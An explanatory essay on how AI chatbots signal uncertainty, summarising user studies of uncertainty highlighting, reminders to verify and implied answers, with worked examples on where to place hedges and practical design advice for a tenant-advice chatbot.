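A single answer often contains several claims, some of which may be much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio and colleagues found that showing readers where the doubt lies can backfire. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from the model GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind each uncertain word.

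The shading made people agree with the model more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% in the group that saw only the answers. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. Those who saw it searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores, and clicked fewer of the links in the answers. Searches fell mostly on questions where the model was right, which would be a sensible way to save time, but people also clicked far fewer links when the model was wrong, about 37 times per 100 answers compared with 67.

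People who saw the diagram may have felt that they didn't need to check for themselves. One of them said the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. None of the displays improved people's final answers, which were right between 62% and 66% of the time in all four groups.

Inaccurate scores probably explain part of this result. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test existing methods, which often give low uncertainty to wrong answers, so they didn't select answers with accurate scores. The shading can also mark words in correct claims, because it shows how improbable each word was when the model produced it, and a word may be improbable only because a synonym was also likely. An experiment with better scores might turn out differently.

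### Where to put the hedges

A numerical example shows how much the placement of hedges matters. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reader follows every answer that has no hedge and half of those that have one. The table compares five ways of placing the hedges:

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
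|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| All 100 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 30 at random (24 right, 6 wrong) | 68 | 17 | 80% |
| 30 that are likelier to be wrong (14 right, 16 wrong) | 73 | 12 | 86% |
| 30 that are likelier to be right (28 right, 2 wrong) | 66 | 19 | 78% |

Hedging every answer halves both the errors she follows and the good advice she uses. This is general scepticism again, since she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong prevents almost as many errors (8), and she loses only 7 right answers instead of 40. In the last row, the model sounds surest when it is wrong, and its hedges leave her with a worse selection of answers than she would have without them.

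She may look up each answer she doesn't follow instead of dropping it. At five minutes per search, a hedge on every answer leads to 50 searches, which take more than four hours and find 10 errors. The well-placed hedges lead to 15 searches, which take an hour and a quarter and find 8 errors.

The example also assumes that she keeps noticing the hedges. If every answer has one, she has good reason to stop reading them, because they don't help her tell which answers are reliable, just as an adviser's confident tone doesn't help if he always sounds certain. Once she ignores the hedges, the first row of the table applies to her again.

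### When good advice goes unused

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how much good advice people stop using when a company tries to reduce overreliance. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers showed good and bad advice about equally often and paid a small bonus for accuracy.

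One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it, because the model might not know their whole situation. A third group saw uncertain words highlighted. The last group saw advice that only implied its answer, so they had to work out what it was recommending. On the logic questions, when the advice conflicted with a person's first answer, the results were:

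| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers both helped people reject wrong advice. People also seemed to use less of the right advice, although on these questions the drops of 14 and 8 points could be due to chance. On the jars, people clearly used less of the helpful advice when it came as an implied answer, which left them to do the last step of the calculation. When the advice would have improved their estimate, 91% of people given plain advice moved at least slightly towards it, compared with 67% of those given implied answers.

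These trade-offs look worse when the advice is usually right. Suppose a person and the model disagree on 100 logic questions. If the model is right on 50 of them, the percentages in the table imply 55 good decisions with plain advice and 57 with highlighting. If it is right on 90, they imply 64 with plain advice and 53 with highlighting. This is only a rough guide, because people might trust a better model more. But an experiment in which half the advice is wrong will make any change that increases caution look more useful than it would be with a model that is usually right.

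The reminder did better than the other two on the logic questions, where it seemed to help people both use right advice and reject wrong advice. This is surprising because ChatGPT's own disclaimer achieved little in other experiments. It may have helped that people had already worked out their own answer and could compare it with the advice. But the improvement was only just statistically significant, and on the jars the reminder didn't reliably improve the balance between using good advice and rejecting bad advice. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would learn to ignore a fixed reminder, but the experiment couldn't test this because nobody saw the reminder more than four times.

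People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had decided. Across all the groups, confidence in the answers to the logic questions rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. When each group was considered alone, this pattern was clear only with highlighting, which is meant to show people where to be careful. Among people who followed the advice, only those who saw the reminder gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

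The changes also slowed people down. In the jar task, people given implied answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those given plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. People also took longer with highlighted advice, and rated it less accurate and less helpful than the plain version. If a company adds such a feature, its customers may ask to have it switched off.

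### Advice for presenting AI answers

Some practical advice follows from these experiments. More can be drawn from the older research on persuasion and memory, but nobody seems to have tested it on the way chatbots write:

| Advice | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Link important claims to pages that support them | Tested, with accurate links | People followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones |
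| Express doubt in the first person | Tested | People relied less on wrong answers than with an impersonal hedge |
| Cut explanation that readers can't use to check the answer | Partly tested | Length raised confidence without helping people judge the answers |
| Keep hedges for answers that are likelier to be wrong | Simulated | People's confidence came closer to the models' accuracy |
| Put links above the explanation | Suggested by researchers | An explanation may make people less inclined to open the links |
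| Point out contradictions and don't just edit them away | Inferred from AI experiments | People followed fewer wrong answers that contradicted themselves |
| Put the doubt in the same sentence as the claim | Inferred from research on people | People can remember a claim after they forget the reason to distrust it |
| Leave out side claims that nobody has checked, or put them as questions | Inferred from research on people | Repetition makes a statement seem truer, but has less effect if people first read it as a question |
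| When correcting an earlier answer, explain what is true instead | Inferred from research on people | People relied less on a retracted detail when they had something to replace it |

The inferred advice has limits. Using a question only suits claims the reader didn't ask about, because a chatbot that answered everything with a question would be maddening. The advice on corrections is based on how people responded to a short story about a minibus crash, and they may behave differently when the mistake concerns their own money.

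Suppose the tenant's chatbot is fairly sure of the general rule on deposits but not of whether it applies to her. It could tell her in one sentence what a landlord may keep a deposit for and link to the statute, instead of writing four tidy paragraphs. It could then add, "I'm not sure this law covers you if you rent a room in your landlord's own home, so it's worth checking that before you write to him." She would then have one thing to look up and know why it matters. The general warning under the text box could stay, but she wouldn't have to depend on it.

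The company would first have to find out whether its chatbot is wrong more often when it hedges. It could take 200 old questions about deposits, have a housing lawyer mark the chatbot's answers, and compare the error rates of answers with and without hedges. If 30% of the hedged answers are wrong and only 5% of the others, the hedges are worth showing. If the figures are 12% and 10%, the hedges will mostly waste people's time. Producing them also takes extra computation, since Steyvers and colleagues had to prompt each model twice, once for the answer and its probability and again for an explanation worded to match.

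A trial with tenants should come next, because displays that seem helpful to designers can lead people to check less, as the diagram of reasoning steps did. The trial should include right and wrong answers in roughly the proportions the chatbot produces, and record which answers people followed, what they looked up and how long it took. It should run for several weeks, since none of these experiments shows whether people still notice hedges after seeing dozens of them.
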